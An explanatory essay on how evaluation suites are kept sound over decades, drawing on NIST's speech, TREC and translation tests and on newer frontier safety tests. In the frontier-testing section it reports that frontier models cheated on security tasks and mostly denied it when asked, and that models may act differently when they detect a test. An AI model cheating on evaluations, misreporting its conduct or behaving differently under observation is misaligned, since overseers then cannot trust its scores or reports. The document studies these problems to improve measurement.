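# The Long-Term Stewardship of AI Evaluation Suites, from NIST's Programs to Frontier Safety Tests

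## What does it mean to look after a test for decades?

Stewarding an AI evaluation suite means keeping its tests sound, comparable and credible over many years, while the systems under test, the sponsors and the government change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done this since 1987, first for speech recognition and later for search, machine translation, face recognition and other technologies. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Those tests are new, so NIST's record is probably the closest available guide to how they will age.

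An early NIST test shows the parts that any such test has. In March 1987 two research groups, at Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, tested their speech recognisers for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, had chosen the material and written the rules. Each group had 100 recorded sentences to transcribe (Pallett, 1987, *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*). In the version for systems not trained on the speaker's voice, ten people read ten sentences each, 836 words in all. The recordings and their correct transcripts formed the *test set*, the items and right answers that an evaluator uses to score systems.

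A *benchmark* is a test set with a fixed task and a fixed scoring rule. The rule has to specify details as small as what counts as a word. Pallett's conventions counted HONG-KONG as one word and BERING STRAIT as two, and a system got credit for a sentence only if it had every word right. Two laboratories that split place names differently could report different scores for identical output. An *evaluation suite* is a group of benchmarks that someone maintains together for one purpose. The *steward* is the institution that builds, guards, revises and retires the suite.

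A score is useful only if the system and its developers have not seen the items beforehand; otherwise it partly measures preparation for those particular items. The items also have to separate systems, so that better ones score visibly higher. Measuring progress requires this year's score to mean the same as last year's, which takes equivalent items, identical scoring and a comparable *test setup* (the prompts, tools, time and software used to run a system on the test).

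The March 1987 test fell short of these conditions, as its organisers recorded. All the test sentences came from a pool of 2,200 that BBN had written, and both groups had the whole pool. Pallett noted that in some cases the grammars in their systems (the rules about which words may follow which) fitted that pool, including the test sentences. Each group also scored its own output with its own software.

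### NIST and its evaluation cycle

According to NIST (2009), Congress founded the agency in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany. It is part of the Department of Commerce, and its stated mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. It took its present name in 1988, according to IEEE's profile, *NIST*, which also calls the agency non-regulatory. NIST does not force anyone to follow a standard. A company that does badly in a NIST evaluation can keep selling its product, and one that dislikes the test can usually stay away. The evaluations therefore depend on companies finding them worth entering.

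In *Challenge Initiatives* (2020), Przybocki, then chief of NIST's Information Access Division, draws the process as a loop with four stages. First, NIST and the research community plan the test and produce a written specification. NIST then prepares the data, with guidelines for the people who label it, and divides it into sets for developing and testing systems. The evaluation produces measurements and an analysis of errors. Finally, participants meet at a workshop to share what they have learned, and planning starts again.

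The speech tests followed this cycle from the start. DARPA's researchers discussed how to test at a meeting in the fall of 1986. The original design called for 1,200 test sentences, but in January 1987 the research groups, the DARPA program manager and the Bureau agreed that 100 were enough, partly because processing took so long. When visitors read sentences aloud to the systems, the systems processed three to five in half an hour. The Bureau sent out the test recordings in the last week of February, and the groups reported their scores at the March meeting. The Bureau then used their results to compare ways of scoring. Two years later, in *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, Pallett (1989) listed a uniform scoring procedure, and software to carry it out, among the agency's accomplishments.

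Later rounds changed the task as well. NIST usually scored speech recognition by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. In the early 1990s the test material was newspaper text read aloud, which left out background noise, music, telephone lines and spontaneous talk. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an account by NIST staff, describes a 1995 pilot study that instead used recordings of the radio business program "Marketplace". The best system had a word error rate of 27%. That result was encouraging enough for the organisers to start acquiring rights to a large body of broadcast news, and NIST ran tests on such material in 1996, 1997 and 1998.

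The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's long-running evaluation of search systems, follows the same cycle. NIST supplies documents and questions, participants run their own systems and return ranked lists, and NIST has people judge the top results, a method called pooling. A committee from government, industry and academia oversees the program, according to NIST's *About TREC*. Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* explains the division of labour partly by cost. No single research team could build a large dataset, but NIST could pay for it once and let everyone use it. Participants then found faults in the dataset, and the next year's dataset drew on their findings.

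NIST's staff see this involvement of researchers as a strength. Soboroff, Awad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Multimedia and Language Tasks* that when developers help create the data and the measures, the technology and the understanding of how to measure it advance together. The obvious weakness is that developers help design tests of their own systems. NIST limits this problem by keeping control of the judging. For TREC and its video offshoot, contractors label the data under NIST's supervision.

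The main series began as follows:

- 1987: speech recognition, with the DARPA test of that March.
- 1992: TREC, which was still running in 2025, when NIST's *Ad-hoc Video Search (AVS)* announced a task that reused the previous year's 20 queries.
- 1996: speaker recognition, the task of deciding whose voice is on a recording, which NIST now evaluates every two years.
- 2001: machine translation, according to NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007).

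Przybocki's chart of the agency's AI evaluations also includes face recognition, along with fingerprint and iris matching. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the newest program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data their developers cannot see.

Few individual tests in a catalogue like NIST's last for decades. Its list of speech and language evaluations, last updated in March 2008, has fourteen entries. Four had closed by then, each after seven years or less, including broadcast news recognition (1996 to 1999) and a series on following news topics (1998 to 2004). NIST continued its routine of running evaluations after those four ended.

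### What wears a test down

A test that does last comes under pressure from exposure of its data, from saturation, and from changes of sponsor or government.

*Contamination* is the exposure of test items or answers to a system or its developers before scoring, so that the score overstates ability. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model can answer 60% of unseen questions of that kind. If 50 of the questions are in its training data with their answers, the model may get all 50 right, plus 90 of the remaining 150. It would then score 70%, and the score alone would not show that ten of those percentage points came from memory.

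Pallett described a slower form of the same problem in 1987. The rules forbade groups from tuning their systems by repeatedly running the test sentences, but allowed them to reuse the sentences to compare different designs. Pallett conceded that these exceptions limited the future value of the material, because reuse on that scale "constitutes training on test material". This can happen without anyone cheating or even looking at the answers, because each time a team keeps the design that scored best, a little information about the test passes into the system.

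*Saturation* is the point at which leading systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Suppose the same 200 questions never leak. In the first year the two best systems score 45% and 70%, a gap of 50 questions. Five years later the two best score 98% and 99%, a gap of two questions, which a couple of mistakes in the answer key could explain. Even a far better successor could beat the 98% system by no more than two percentage points.

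A change of sponsor or government can spoil a test even if its questions are still secret and hard. Imagine an agency that gives a 500-question test every year for five years, and the best score climbs from 40% to 60%. A new government then halves the budget and asks for different subjects. The agency skips two years and returns with 500 new questions, on which the best system scores 55%. Systems may have got worse, or the new questions may be harder. If the agency has kept the winning system from year five, it can run that system on the new questions. A score of 45% would mean that the test had become harder and the newer system was better. If the people who knew how to run the old system have left, the first five years of results are of little use for comparison.

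These pressures also conflict. Keeping items unchanged makes results easier to compare over time but gives developers longer to learn the items. Replacing them protects against contamination but breaks the series unless someone links the old version to the new. Replacing and linking both cost money every year, which a new sponsor may not see a reason to spend.

### Tests of dangerous ability

A *frontier safety evaluation* tests whether one of the most capable AI models can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale published in October 2026, tests ability. It should help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other evaluations test conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, gave five frontier models computer security tasks and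 watched for cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. Results of either kind can matter well beyond research, because some developers and governments have named a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards apply.

At the end of 2026, developers run many of these tests on their own models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the US government has largely trusted the industry to police itself. Government institutes also test models. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and the United States has a centre at NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which works through voluntary agreements. Both belong to the ten-member International Network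 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which in July 2026 published guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance draws on the work of independent groups such as METR, which has written a protocol for testing AI agents.

The government institutes' position somewhat resembles NIST's old one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. But a research group that entered TREC could hope to learn something and perhaps outperform other groups. A developer has less to gain from a finding that its model would help someone make a weapon, so the institutes may be less able to rely on goodwill than NIST was with search engines.

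A regulator might need such results to be comparable over years to judge whether the danger is growing, and how fast. The AI Security Institute, for example, has published a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which stay on the developer's computers. On computer-security tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government could use the gap to estimate how soon after a dangerous skill appears in a closed model anyone will be able to download a model with the same skill. But if the tasks or the test setup had changed between the two measurements, the gap might have seemed to narrow when it hadn't.

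The public has a related interest in checking companies' safety claims. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency drives cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards. Published crash results let an outsider check a manufacturer's claim that its cars have become safer. To check a similar claim about AI models, an outsider would need results for the older and newer models from tests that measure the same thing.

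Holding a test steady is harder with these models than it was with speech recognisers. Under the International Network's guidance, scoring should always stay the same, but prompts and settings may vary, because a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what it could do. Evaluators who want to know the worst a model can do therefore adjust the setup for each new model, so part of any rise in the score may come from the evaluators' skill. Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and evaluators cannot yet reliably measure whether a model has recognised a test when it does not express this. In January 2026, after almost forty years of running evaluations, NIST asked for comments on draft advice about automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for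 sound and repeatable AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

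## How did TREC build tests that could still measure systems invented twenty years later?

Around 1990, search research had as few shared practices as language-model testing has now. Research groups usually still tested systems on small sets of documents, a method dating from the 1960s, when the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues at Cranfield, England, compared ways of indexing using 1,400 documents and 225 requests. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, recalls growing dissatisfaction with these small sets. Groups that shared a set did not work together to measure results in the same way, and companies that ran search systems doubted that findings from so few documents would hold for their own far larger collections.

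In 1991 DARPA asked NIST to build a large collection for testing the search technology in its Tipster project. NIST proposed adding a workshop where research groups could discuss how to test, and DARPA agreed. Donna Harman, who prepared the first TREC, set a target of a million documents. Some techniques that seemed certain to help, such as searching for phrases, had repeatedly shown no gain on small collections, and Harman thought a larger one might show a benefit. Language Log's *TREC* (2025), by someone who helped gather the material, describes truckloads of tapes in incompatible formats and a scramble for distribution rights. The published collection had 1,077,909 documents, including newswire stories, patents and Department of Energy reports. Twenty-two groups took part in 1992.

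The result is called a *test collection* and consists of documents, *topics* (written statements of what someone wants to find) and judgments of which documents are relevant to which topic. NIST's assessors write many of the topics and make the judgments. Most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts, according to Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*. A *run* is the set of ranked lists that one system returns for all the topics.

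### Pooling

In the earliest collections, people judged every document for every topic. TREC-8, the 1999 edition, had about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so doing the same would have taken about 26 million judgments. Judging a random sample would have been little use because relevant documents were so rare. The assessors eventually found 4,728, about 95 per topic, so a thousand documents drawn at random for a topic would probably have included none of them.

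TREC instead used the participants' own systems to choose what to judge:

1. Each participant sends NIST its runs, in the order in which it would like NIST to judge them.
2. NIST selects a fixed number of runs from each participant, following that order.
3. For each topic, NIST takes the top documents from every selected run, usually the top 100, and merges them into one *pool* without duplicates.
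4. An assessor judges every document in the pool without knowing which systems returned it.
5. NIST counts every document outside the pool as not relevant.

NIST can then score any run on these judgments, including runs it left out of the pools and runs from systems that nobody has built yet. TREC-8 received 129 runs from 41 participants, and NIST pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of them. If those runs had all returned different documents, each topic would have had 7,100 to judge. Their results overlapped so much that the average pool held about 1,700, and the whole collection required 86,830 judgments.

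The scores are based on two measures. *Precision* is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. If a topic has 20 known relevant documents and a system's top ten results include six of them, the system's precision at ten is 60% and its recall at ten is 30%.

*Average precision* also accounts for the order of the list. An evaluator calculates the precision at the rank of each relevant document in the list, adds these values, and divides by the number of all known relevant documents, including any the system missed. TREC then averages over the topics to get mean average precision. TREC needs many topics because, as Voorhees points out in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, the choice of topic affects a score more than the choice of system does.

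A pool can miss relevant documents that a later system finds. Suppose NIST pools the top three documents from systems A, B and C for one topic. The nine results include only six different documents, d1 to d6, and the assessor finds d1, d2 and d5 relevant. Years later, a new system, D, returns d7, which is relevant but was never judged, followed by d2 and d1.

| System | Top three documents | Average precision, original judgments | Average precision after an assessor judges d7 relevant |
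|---|---|---|---|
| A | d1, d2, d3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | d2, d4, d1 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| C | d4, d6, d5 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| D | d7, d2, d1 | 0.39 | 0.75 |

Under the original judgments, d7 counts as irrelevant. D's relevant documents are then at ranks two and three, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3, so D scores (1/2 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.39. That puts it third of four, and a researcher who relied on these judgments would have rejected it. Once an assessor has judged d7 relevant, all three of D's documents are relevant and the topic has four known relevant documents, so D scores (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 and comes first. The other systems' scores fall because each has now missed one more relevant document.

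### How much did the pools miss?

In 1998 Justin Zobel published a way to estimate this harm without any new judgments. It treats each run in the pools as if it had been submitted after the judging. The evaluator removes from the judgments the relevant documents that only this run found, scores the run again and compares the two results. In the example, only C found d5. Without C in the pool, d5 would not have been judged and C would have scored zero instead of 0.11. A and B found the same relevant documents as each other, so neither score would have dropped.

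The losses at TREC were small. On the TREC-5 collection, from 1996, the relevant documents that only one run had found raised that run's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. On TREC-3, from two years earlier, the average was 2.2%. Zobel and Harman each found that the pools had missed some relevant documents, mostly on topics that already had many. But the missing documents were spread evenly across runs, so they had little effect on how the systems ranked.

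Assessors' opinions were another possible source of error, since two people often disagree about whether a document is relevant. NIST obtained three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics from TREC-4. The sets differed, but the ranking of the systems was much the same whichever set NIST used.

Zobel's method can only show bias against the kinds of system that took part, because those are the only systems it can remove.

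### Re-judging a 1999 collection

That blind spot began to matter with neural search systems. Older systems mostly match the words in a query with the words in a document, while neural ones learn from large amounts of text which passages mean similar things. Sceptics argued that neural systems would find relevant documents that the systems of the 1990s had all missed. These documents would count as errors under the old collections, as d7 did, and researchers would underrate the new systems. This worry was a large part of why TREC began a track in 2017 in which newer systems could contribute to the pools.

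Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested the argument on TREC-8. They produced five new runs. Two used BM25, an older word-matching formula, and three used different types of neural model. They pooled the top 50 documents from these runs and from 52 of the 1999 runs that NIST had not pooled at the time, then removed those that already had judgments, which left 3,842 documents. The original assessors were no longer available, so new ones first read the old judgments to get a sense of how their predecessors had decided.

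They found 158 relevant documents, about 4% of those they judged, and none for 18 of the 50 topics. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents, fewer than one for every two topics. They then ranked all 134 runs (129 old and five new) twice, once using the original judgments and once using the enlarged set.

They compared the two rankings using *Kendall's tau*, the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed ones score −1. The tau was 0.9933 for mean average precision and 0.9991 for precision at ten. With 134 runs there are 8,911 pairs, so about 30 pairs changed order on the first measure and about four on the second. The best neural run moved from 52nd place to 51st.

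System rankings on individual topics were less stable, though averaging over 50 topics hid the jumps. On one topic with only 28 known relevant documents, the assessors found four more, and a neural run rose 53 places even though its score increased only from 0.002 to 0.019.

The paper acknowledges that a future system could still find many unjudged relevant documents, and that only judging the whole collection would rule this out. It describes this as unlikely, because such a system would have to rank its new finds above most of the known relevant documents on many topics. The paper also acknowledges that its neural models were trained on other data and not adapted to this collection. Two of the three scored below plain BM25, so the experiment did not test the case the sceptics had in mind, a new system clearly better than the old ones. The results are good evidence that TREC-8 gives ordinary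 neural systems a fair score, and weaker evidence that it does so for outstanding ones.

TREC-8 probably held up because people had searched it so thoroughly. Thirteen of the 1999 runs were manual, meaning that a person helped with the search, in some cases by reading results and trying again. Of the 4,728 relevant documents, 1,131 had been found only by manual runs. When Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents and pooled the new runs with automatic ones from 1999, they recovered fewer than 100 of them. The ranking of existing systems hardly changed, with a tau of 0.98 for mean average precision, because the automatic systems had never found those documents. But with the documents missing, a later automatic system that searched as well as a patient person would have lost credit for much of what it found.

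The choice of topics also helped. Assessors tried out each topic with a few searches and aimed for ones with fairly few relevant documents, so that the pools could capture most of them.

### Where pooling fails

Pools of a fixed depth stop working when the collection grows. Documents that repeat the topic's words tend to fill the top of every system's list. In a collection of modest size, the top 100 also includes relevant documents that use other words. In a very large one it may not, and then the assessors never see those documents and a system that is good at finding them gets no credit. NIST found this bias in a collection from TREC 2005. Deepening the pools to match the collection's growth would have cost too much.

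TREC tried several cheaper ways of choosing documents. One, tried in 2017, took the next document from whichever run had most reliably supplied relevant ones. In experiments Voorhees describes, this method could be unfair when the budget was small. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100, and about a third of the relevant documents the method selected came from that run.

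The worst failure came in 2021, in the Deep Learning track, which tested neural systems on web pages. According to *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021), the track's collections from the two previous years had been complete enough to reuse. For 2021 the organisers enlarged the set of documents from 3.2 million to 11.9 million, and a set of short passages from 8.8 million to 138 million, while the budget for judging stayed about the same. Assessors judged the top ten results from all runs, and software then suggested further documents based on what they had already found relevant.

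In the TREC 2021 deep learning track, more than half of the documents judged were relevant on 40 of the 57 document-retrieval topics, so many more relevant documents probably went unjudged. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*, record that the organisers warned participants about reusing the data elsewhere. Soboroff, in *Overview of TREC 2021*, calls the data "likely not a reusable collection", because some runs' scores changed greatly when NIST removed the relevant documents found only by the team that submitted the run.

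*Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) states the same conclusion without the "likely". It adds that the collection had problems evaluating even the systems that took part in building it. Recall was unreliable because nobody knew how many relevant documents there were. Precision near the top of the list was saturated because many systems could easily fill their first ten places with relevant results.

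NIST later added 9,255 judgments to study the problem and published the enlarged sets. NIST's *2021 Deep Learning Track* (2022) says users must not compare scores from the original judgments with scores from the enlarged sets. In the example above, that would mean comparing A's old 0.67 with D's new 0.75.

In 2022 the track concentrated its budget by having assessors judge only passages, and only one from each group of near-duplicates (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*). They also dropped a question if at least half of the first 100 passages were relevant. The organisers were more confident that others could reuse the resulting set of 76 questions. The drawback is that the test leaves out questions with very many good answers, which people presumably ask search engines all the time.

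Written answers are a harder case than large collections. Many TREC tracks now test *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer that cites them. Assessors list the points that a good answer should contain. For "What is a golden parachute?", one point might be that it pays executives who lose their jobs. The assessors check whether each cited document supports the sentence that cites it, and which points the supported sentences cover.

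Judgments of generated answers are hard to reuse because each new system writes new text that someone has to read. When a new system instead returns a newspaper article that an assessor judged in 1999, the old judgment still applies because the article hasn't changed. Soboroff and Awad conclude that the current methods for judging generated answers take a lot of labour and do not create reusable collections.

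### Language models as assessors

Having a language model do the judging could save that labour. The evidence for doing so mostly concerns how systems are ranked. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites studies in which rankings based on models' judgments agreed with those based on people's, with a tau of 0.8 or higher, and in which models generally did better than crowdsourced workers. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that models are also cheap to run at scale and often more consistent with themselves than people are.

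Results on written answers are similar but more uneven. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares human and model judges on answers from 45 systems to 36 queries. The judges decided whether cited documents supported the text. The tau between the human and model rankings of the systems was around 0.8, according to *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026). That paper also presents a model judge for a track on whether news articles are trustworthy. The judge reached a tau of 0.678 on one of the track's two tasks and 0.872 on the other.

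Models agree with people much less on single documents than on rankings of systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that five groups submitted 36 runs of automatic relevance judgments, and the best matched the assessors on only 30% to 34%. The rankings can still agree closely. Human assessors also disagree with each other about documents, but the order of systems survives because their disagreements don't consistently help or hurt one kind of system. Models' errors may not be so evenly spread.

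Voorhees's own experiment suggests that it may not. A language model re-judged about 80,000 of the TREC-8 documents that people had judged in 1999. The model and the people agreed on about 36% of the documents that either called relevant. The two resulting rankings of systems by mean average precision had a fairly high tau of 0.880, but the manual runs moved a great deal, and one fell 74 places out of 129. A judge with this fault would be most misleading about systems that search differently from the rest, which a reusable collection needs to measure fairly.

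A high tau can hide such a fault. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) explains that TREC usually receives some very good runs and some very poor ones, and that almost any set of judgments will rank the good runs above the poor ones. Those easy pairs raise tau even if the judge's labels put the best systems in the wrong order.

*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) lists other objections to using models as judges: bias, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and circularity. Circularity arises when a search system ranks its results with the same model as the judge, or a similar one. The score then largely measures agreement between the two, and a developer can raise it by copying the judge without improving the search. *TRUE* (2025), which proposes its own model-based method, uses two different models to reduce this problem.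 It also reports that models' grades bunch in the middle of the scale, which blurs the difference between a good document and an excellent one. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) summarises the view of some researchers that models should not fully replace people as the source of correct answers. *LLMs as Assessors* describes a compromise in which the model would decide the cases where its confidence is high and people would decide the rest.

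TREC's tracks have begun to use model judges, and each track chooses its own. According to TREC's proposal for a new track, AutoJudge, there is little evidence that these choices are the best. AutoJudge collects runs from other tracks and tests how well automatic judges score them. A pilot used data from TREC 2025. Its main measure was Kendall's tau against the official rankings, with other measures to follow. TREC's *Call for Participation* lists AutoJudge among the seven tracks for 2026.

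TREC's call for 2027 tracks (TREC, 2026) describes automatic assessment as necessary for work on generated answers, but still a research topic rather than accepted practice. Organisers may propose it if they explain how they will validate it, but a correlation with past TREC rankings is "not sufficient". This rule makes sense given the TREC-8 results, since agreement on old systems is weak evidence of agreement on a new kind. But human judging is getting harder to secure. The same call requires every proposal to include a plan for judging without NIST's resources, because NIST cannot predict that far ahead what it will be able to pay for.

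## Who may see the test data, and what does each arrangement protect?

TREC publishes its topics and judgments after each round so that researchers can keep using them, but anyone can then tune a system to them. Other NIST evaluations depend on *held-back data*, also called sequestered data, which the steward does not publish. The steward still has to decide who runs each system on that data.

A test can leak through its inputs, its answers or its scores. The inputs are the recordings, texts or images that a system works on. A developer who has them can study their subjects and vocabulary and collect similar training material, even without the answers. A developer who also has the answers can train a system on the test itself. Scores reveal less, but repeated scoring gradually gives away information too.

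Przybocki lists seven styles of evaluation that NIST was using by 2020. They differ mainly in what leaves NIST and what comes back.

| Style | What NIST sends out | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Simple challenge | A complete kit | The participant's own report of its improvement over a baseline |
| Honor system | Inputs without answers | System output |
| Assessor | Inputs for which nobody has made a full set of answers | System output, which NIST pools for people to judge |
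| Prize | Varies, sometimes by stage | Varies, sometimes by stage |
| Progress | The same inputs in successive years, which participants delete after use | System output |
| Leaderboard | Inputs, or a specification | System output or a working system, whenever the participant is ready |
| System delivery | A specification and tools for checking software | A working system |

### Trusting the participants

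In a simple challenge, participants have everything they need to score themselves. This makes it easy for newcomers to enter and leaves the steward little to do once the kit is ready. But it does not prevent leaks, and readers of the results have to trust that a participant did not train on the answers or try fifty versions before reporting one.

Under the honor system, NIST keeps the answers and does the scoring, but participants run their own systems. NIST can evaluate hundreds of systems quickly because it doesn't have to install any of them. But the inputs are on the participants' computers, so someone could listen to a recording and correct the transcript by hand.

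NIST uses rules to discourage this. For a 2019 test of software that detects activities in video, NIST (2019) had participants agree not to probe the test videos manually. It also expected them to share their training data after the first round in which they used it. Those who could not share it had to tell NIST what kind of data it was and what restricted its distribution. Disclosure gives other people a chance to notice test material in a system, although it cannot keep that material out.

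TREC uses the assessor style, in which assessors create the answers after the test from the participants' output, so the answers cannot leak beforehand. The main drawback is the work of judging.

A prize challenge is one of these arrangements with money added to attract people from outside the field. NIST offered $125,000 in a 2018 challenge on navigation displays in virtual reality and $425,000 in a 2019 challenge on interfaces that work by touch. Prize money also gives participants more reason to cheat.

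Some prize challenges have a qualifying stage. In a video software challenge described in NIST's evaluation plan (NIST, 2018), participants first ran their systems on their own hardware and submitted the results, and the top eight went on to a second stage. With this arrangement, a steward can save the checks that take the most resources for the finalists. But someone who cheats in the first stage may take an honest competitor's place, even if the second stage exposes the cheating.

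### The speech tests of 2004

In the fall of 2004 NIST tested systems that transcribed broadcast news and telephone conversations in English, Mandarin and Arabic. DARPA was paying research groups to develop such systems under its EARS program, and other groups could volunteer for the test. Participants ran their own systems, so NIST trusted them to follow the rules, which were unusually detailed.

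Its main measure for transcripts was word error rate, the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken. Software counts the errors by matching the system's transcript to a human one in the way that gives the fewest errors.

Suppose a newsreader says "the minister said the talks would resume on Tuesday morning" and the system writes "the minister said talks would resume on a Tuesday warning". The system has missed the second "the", added an "a" and turned "morning" into "warning". Three errors in ten spoken words give an error rate of 30%. All errors count the same, although "warning" would confuse a reader much more than a missing "the". Extra words count as errors too, so a system that adds enough of them can have an error rate above 100%.

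The *Fall 2004 Rich Transcription (RT-04F) Evaluation Plan* (2004) also sets rules for spelling and hesitations. NIST took spellings from a standard reference such as the *American Heritage Dictionary*, or searched the internet for the most common form if the reference did not settle the question. A hesitation such as "um" counted as a spoken word, but leaving it out did not count as an error. NIST kept these rules unchanged from the spring 2003 test, so they could not account for a change in scores between the two tests.

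However, the recordings and their sources were new, and fresh material costs money. In a related task, systems had to mark hesitations and places where speakers corrected themselves. People first had to label these in the recordings, which was so expensive that the organisers simplified the labels.

In the required version of each task, systems received only the audio and had to process it without human help. Each group also had to name one *primary* system for each task it entered. It could submit others, but NIST compared those only with the group's own systems. Without this rule, a group could have entered ten versions and drawn attention to the one that happened to suit the recordings best.

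DARPA's accuracy targets for its contractors assumed that a system would take at most ten hours to process an hour of broadcast news, or twenty for an hour of telephone speech. The limit applied to the total time across all processors, so a group could not meet it by spreading the work over more machines. Time spent removing echoes from telephone recordings did not count, which made processing times easier to compare with those from earlier years, when NIST had removed the echoes before sending out the recordings.

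DARPA's contractors also had to take a *progress test*, in which a steward gives the same participants the same held-back data in successive years to measure their improvement. Volunteers did not receive this data. The plan gives no reason for the restriction, but a plausible one is that each additional participant means another copy to track, and DARPA had more control over groups it was paying. As Przybocki describes this kind of test, participants delete the data once they have processed it.

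Each contractor had to run the same system on the progress test and the new recordings. Otherwise, it could have entered a separate system for the progress test, tuned to the old material.

The two results are also more informative together. Suppose a contractor's error rate on the progress test falls from 15% to 12% in a year, while the same system has a 14% error rate on the new recordings. The fall to 12% suggests that the system has improved. But the error rates alone don't show whether the gap between 12% and 14% arose because the new recordings are harder or because the contractor gradually fitted its system to the old ones, in which case part of the improvement isn't real.

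### A translation test used three times

NIST also ran a progress test for machine translation into English. It consisted of 135 Arabic and 122 Chinese documents, taken from newswires and the web in 2007, with four independent human translations of each. NIST (2013) reports that it used these texts unchanged in 2008, 2009 and 2012, and that they remained unseen between tests.

That secrecy still depended partly on the participants. They ran their own systems, so they needed the Arabic and Chinese texts, and only the human translations were kept from them. A group that kept a copy of the texts could have collected similar material before the next round. Nothing in the results shows that any group did, but the arrangement could not rule it out.

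NIST's main score was *BLEU*, which measures how much of a translation's wording, in sequences of up to four words, also appears in the human translations. It runs from 0 to 1. Some of the results on the progress test were:

| Developer and source language | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBN, Arabic | 0.4186 | 0.4379 | 0.4951 |
| AppTek, Arabic | 0.4195 | 0.3955 | Did not enter |
| BBN, Chinese | 0.3055 | 0.3153 | 0.3292 |
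| National Research Council Canada, Chinese | 0.2480 | 0.2811 | 0.3372 |

BBN's score on Arabic rose by 0.0193 between 2008 and 2009. Easier material or a new scoring rule cannot explain the rise, because both years used the same texts and human translations, and NIST rescored the 2008 output with its newer software. The progress test was meant to rule out both explanations.

The scores show less about what BBN had improved, because its 2008 entry, unlike its 2009 entry, combined the output of several systems. They also don't show whether a reader would have noticed the difference, because BLEU rewards wording that matches a human translation, and a good translation can use other words.

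AppTek's drop of 0.0240 is just as hard to interpret. The newer system may have been worse overall, or AppTek may have adapted it to other kinds of text in a way that lowered its score on these. AppTek had also entered a track with fewer limits on training data, so a change in data could explain the drop.

The progress test was designed to compare each developer with its own earlier results. The 2009 scores do not show that BBN had better methods than AppTek. BBN competed in the track with restricted training data, and NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) warned that problems with processing older test sets could make comparisons between developers less meaningful.

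Results from a group of developers can also mislead if some of them drop out. NIST's progress tables include only developers who took part more than once. A developer whose system had stopped improving might well have stayed away, and the remaining scores would then make the field look more successful than it was.

The 2012 Chinese evaluation also included new material, which helps show whether gains on the progress test came from overfitting. On the progress test, the Canadian group scored 0.0342 below BBN in 2009 and 0.0080 above it in 2012. If it had caught up only by fitting its system to the old texts, it should have fallen behind on new ones. But the two were almost level on the new 2012 test, with 0.3099 for the Canadian system and 0.3102 for BBN's, which is good evidence that most of the Canadian group's gain was real.

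The new material also shows why NIST needed a progress test. On the part that came from a different domain, the same BBN system scored 0.2140. BBN's technology had improved on the unchanged texts, but someone who knew only that it had scored 0.3153 in 2009 and 0.2140 in 2012 might have thought it had become much worse.

An overall score can also hide differences within the unchanged texts. BBN's overall Chinese score rose between 2009 and 2012 because its newswire score rose from 0.3481 to 0.3870, even though its web text score fell from 0.2697 to 0.2443.

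After the 2012 round, NIST let participants inspect all the texts and human translations. It noted that this material could no longer be used for progress tests because participants had now seen it. The series that began in 2008 therefore could not continue on the same terms. In April 2013 the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, released the whole set with the scoring software, so researchers could use it to develop new systems or scoring methods.

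### Leaderboards

On a leaderboard, participants submit when they are ready and see their scores while the evaluation is still open. The answers remain hidden, so the main danger is that participants learn from the scores.

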